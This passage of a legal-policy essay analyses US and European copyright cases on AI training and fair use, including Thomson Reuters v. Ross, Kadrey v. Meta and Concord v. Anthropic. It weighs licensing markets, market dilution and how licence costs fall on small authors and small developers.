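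Courts have answered the circularity objection by counting only some licensing markets. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a case about an oil company's photocopying of scientific journals, the Second Circuit counted lost licence fees only in markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. The publishers' lost fees counted because they had already set up a clearing house that sold permission to photocopy. A poet who invented a fee for classroom copying during her lawsuit would probably fail the test. The test avoids circularity because it depends on whether people were really buying and selling such licences. Judge Stein, who is hearing the New York Times case, has to apply this test.

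An AI company that buys a licence to end a lawsuit can make fair use harder to claim for every developer, including itself. The law professor James Gibson described the general process in *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (2007). Cautious users pay for licences they may not need, because a licence is cheaper than a lawsuit. The licences then become evidence of a market, courts find less copying fair, and more users have to pay.

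In the Suno case, Magistrate Judge Levenson took the view that a settlement is weak evidence about a market. This spiral would slow if other judges agreed. The view is sound for a payment that ends a claim over past copying, but less convincing for a licence covering models the developer has not yet built.

Trial judges have so far disagreed about which harms count.

| Ruling | Was the training fair use? | Lost training licences | Competition from AI output that copies nothing | What happened next |
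|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, February 2025 | No | Counted, even as a potential market | Not the issue, since the system wrote nothing | Upheld on appeal, September 2026 |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, June 2025 | Yes | Did not count | Did not count | Settled without an appeal |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, June 2025 | Yes, on the evidence in that case | Did not count | Could count, if proved | No appeal by July 2026 |

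Relying on existing licensing markets favours owners who already sell licences. Newspapers, record labels and textbook publishers can produce signed contracts, but a part-time blogger can't because no developer has offered her one, even though a developer may have copied her posts just as it copied the Times. Judges who follow the Texaco test strictly may find that training on news articles is unfair but training on her posts is fair.

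### Market dilution in Kadrey v. Meta

Judge Chhabria rejected the licence argument but accepted market dilution, the theory that large numbers of generated books can harm the market for the books a developer copied. A reader who buys a generated romance novel for a dollar may not buy a human-written one, even if the generated novel copies none of its sentences.

Chhabria expected that large numbers of AI-generated mysteries would hardly affect sales of Agatha Christie's books but might keep an unknown writer from finding enough readers to continue writing. He thought that training without permission would be unlawful in many cases. Meta won because the plaintiffs lacked evidence, and the law firm Fenwick described the ruling as a roadmap for other authors.

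The writers Chhabria worried about most are the least able to follow the roadmap. If a novelist sells 2,000 copies of one book and 1,600 of the next, the drop might come from generated books, a dull cover or a bad month for publishing. A large publisher can isolate the effect of generated books by comparing thousands of titles, some in genres those books have flooded and some in genres they have hardly touched. If the publishers suing Meta in New York manage this, a later court may accept that dilution happens, but the novelist will still have to show that it happened to her kind of book.

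The Electronic Frontier Foundation's brief disputes the theory itself. It argues that copyright doesn't protect ideas or styles, so losing readers to a book that took only those isn't a loss the law recognises. It adds that the use in question is the developer's copying, and that users, not the developer, produce the competing books. It also notes that portrait painters once feared the camera, but portrait painting later revived.

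The comparison with painting is only partly reassuring, because a revival of the trade doesn't help a painter who had already given it up. The legal objection is stronger. It is hard to see how a court could count dilution without giving authors some control over competition in their genre, which copyright has always refused them. Chhabria would reply that he was considering whether to excuse copying that had taken place, and that writing a competing romance novel requires no such excuse.

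### The first appeal, Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, is the only appeals court to have ruled on AI training so far. Its decision of 29 September 2026, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), concerned a legal search engine that does not generate content.

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court ruling. Ross, founded by three computer science students from Toronto, wanted to build a search engine that answered questions in plain English with passages from about ten million rulings, which nobody owns. To train it, Ross hired a company that wrote some 25,000 memos. Each memo posed a legal question and listed four to six passages, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The memo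 writers took thousands of their questions from Westlaw headnotes, and the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, found that the memos copied 2,243 headnotes so closely that no jury could disagree.

The appeals court upheld his ruling that the copying infringed copyright and was not fair use. In summarising the decision, Judge Montgomery-Reeves relied on the facts that Ross aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Ross had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. She called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's AI was not generative.

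Judge Bibas had also counted harm to a potential market for training licences, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). The appeals court did not mention licences in its summary of why Ross lost, and upholding a result does not mean adopting every reason for it. The case therefore gives a newspaper weaker support for an argument about lost licensing than for one about direct competition.

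The ruling is the first by a federal appeals court on AI training and fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that lawyers expect to argue about its reach in the generative AI cases almost at once. Within ten days, two advocacy groups had drawn opposite lessons from it. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, treated it as a warning to companies like OpenAI in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called it a disservice to fair use. It also objected that the court had misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect an expression when there are only a few ways to express the idea, as when accurately summarising a rule of law in a sentence or two.

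Each reading has some support. Ross copied to build a commercial rival, and OpenAI and Microsoft also sell products that answer questions people might otherwise take to a newspaper. But before the ruling, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, listed three differences between Ross's case and those against chatbot companies: Ross's system did not generate text, headnotes are not very creative, and Ross competed with Westlaw more directly than a chatbot competes with most books. The first and third help chatbot companies, and the second hurts them because novels get stronger protection than headnotes.

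In April 2026 the same court had held that UpCodes, a website that republished building standards which had become law, was probably making fair use of them. According to Sterne Kessler, a law firm, the deciding factor was the standards body's failure to prove that UpCodes had taken over its market. Together, the two decisions put a lot of weight on evidence of harm. Thomson Reuters could show that customers had switched, but few individual authors could produce similar evidence.

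The case also fits Galanter's account. Thomson Reuters sued a small, direct competitor over close copying and pursued the case for six years. An owner choosing a case to take to an appeals court would want a similar one.

### Song lyrics and Anthropic

The next ruling may come from Judge Eumi Lee in California, in *Concord v. Anthropic*. Three music publishers, Universal, Concord and ABKCO, say Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and through Claude's output. They have asked Lee to rule without a trial (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the training was fair use and that users cause any lyrics to appear (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). The Munich court rejected a similar argument when it held Suno, not the user, responsible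 for Suno's output.

Judge Lee postponed a hearing planned for July to 21 October. She had paused the case for 90 days after the publishers tried to drop two claims and new related suits arrived, ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reported. At the hearing she seemed open to Anthropic's defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of output were in dispute, Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported. On 4 November she dismissed the $3 billion suit but let the publishers try again, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. By early December she had not ruled on fair use for the 499 songs.

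If the judge rules, one side will probably appeal unless they settle. A settlement would leave a third trial court ruling on generative AI that no appeals court has reviewed.

### Whether small owners gain when large ones win

Organisations of small rights owners seem to think they share interests with large rights holders in these cases. In the Concord case, the American Association of Independent Music, the Songwriters of North America and the Artist Rights Alliance signed the same brief as the Recording Industry Association of America, which represents the major labels. Five months before that brief, the Artist Rights Alliance had asked whether Universal's deal with Udio would protect independent artists at all. The Authors Guild signed a brief with the publishers' trade association. The list of briefs comes from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, whose author joined one for Anthropic. In the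 Ross case, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity and the Writers Guild of America West supported Thomson Reuters.

Small claimants can benefit from rulings in cases they did not bring. If an appeals court held that training a generative model needs permission, a songwriter with three registered songs would have a claim that she lacks under Judge Alsup's reasoning, without having paid for the litigation. Tony Justice has already benefited in this way from the ruling on stream-ripping in the labels' case.

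How much an individual songwriter gains from a large rights holder's court win depends on why the rights holder won. She can use a ruling that training on songs is not fair use, but can hardly use one based on a rival product, a publisher's sales figures or a licence that only large catalogues can sell. Large rights holders naturally lead with their best evidence, which is often of this narrower kind, and nobody in the case has a reason to ask the judge to rule on a broader ground that would help people outside it.

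Even with a favorable rule, a songwriter would still need to register her songs and find a lawyer. Unless a class action covers her, she will probably collect nothing directly from the rule. She might benefit if developers responded to it by licensing music through a collecting society. Before the Ross decision, the law firm Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* predicted that a win for Thomson Reuters would speed up licensing deals.

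### Licences that only large developers can afford

The Electronic Frontier Foundation mainly worries that a duty to license millions of works would limit who can build AI, favouring companies that can afford the deals and the relatively few owners able to offer them. In its brief, the foundation gives the example of Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages and gives the collection away. A study cited in the brief found that at least 64 per cent of large language models published between 2019 and 2023 used Common Crawl's data. The collection now exceeds 9.5 petabytes, and tracing the owner of every page would be practically impossible. The foundation also fears that licensing would lead to worse tools, such as medical models trained without articles whose publishers refused a licence.

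Ross's case shows that owners can shut out a small developer even without a licence fee. Thomson Reuters refused to license its headnotes to Ross and used them to train its own search product. Ross closed in early 2021, months after Thomson Reuters sued, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. The appeals court ruled more than five years after Ross closed. Some newer legal research firms supported Ross in *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025), arguing that broad copyright protection lets owners monopolise a market.

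Thomson Reuters can fairly reply that it had paid editors to write the headnotes. Ross could have hired lawyers to write questions directly from the rulings, which are free. That would have cost more, but probably less than the lawsuit.

The foundation's case is stronger for the open web than for books and recordings, where owners are easier to find and some already sell licences. A court that followed the Texaco test could require payment for novels without requiring it for every page in Common Crawl. The foundation objects that the training market is too new to count as traditional. If judges accept that, they will deny authors a market partly because developers copied works before they began buying licences.

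The form of the price also matters a great deal, because a fixed price per book is harder for small developers to pay than a share of revenue. At $3,000 a book, a developer training on 500,000 books would pay $1.5 billion, whether it was OpenAI or a company with ten employees. At 5 per cent of revenue, a start-up earning $2 million a year would owe $100,000, and a developer earning $20 billion would owe $1 billion. STIM's Swedish licence includes a share of revenue, while the Anthropic settlement, like most payments for past harm, was a fixed sum.

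A judge deciding fair use can only say whether the developer needed permission, so the parties negotiate the price themselves, often in private. A developer that can easily pay $1.5 billion has little reason to resist a fixed fee that its smaller rivals could never match, and a copyright owner who wants cash now has little reason to object. Start-ups and their future customers have no part in those talks.
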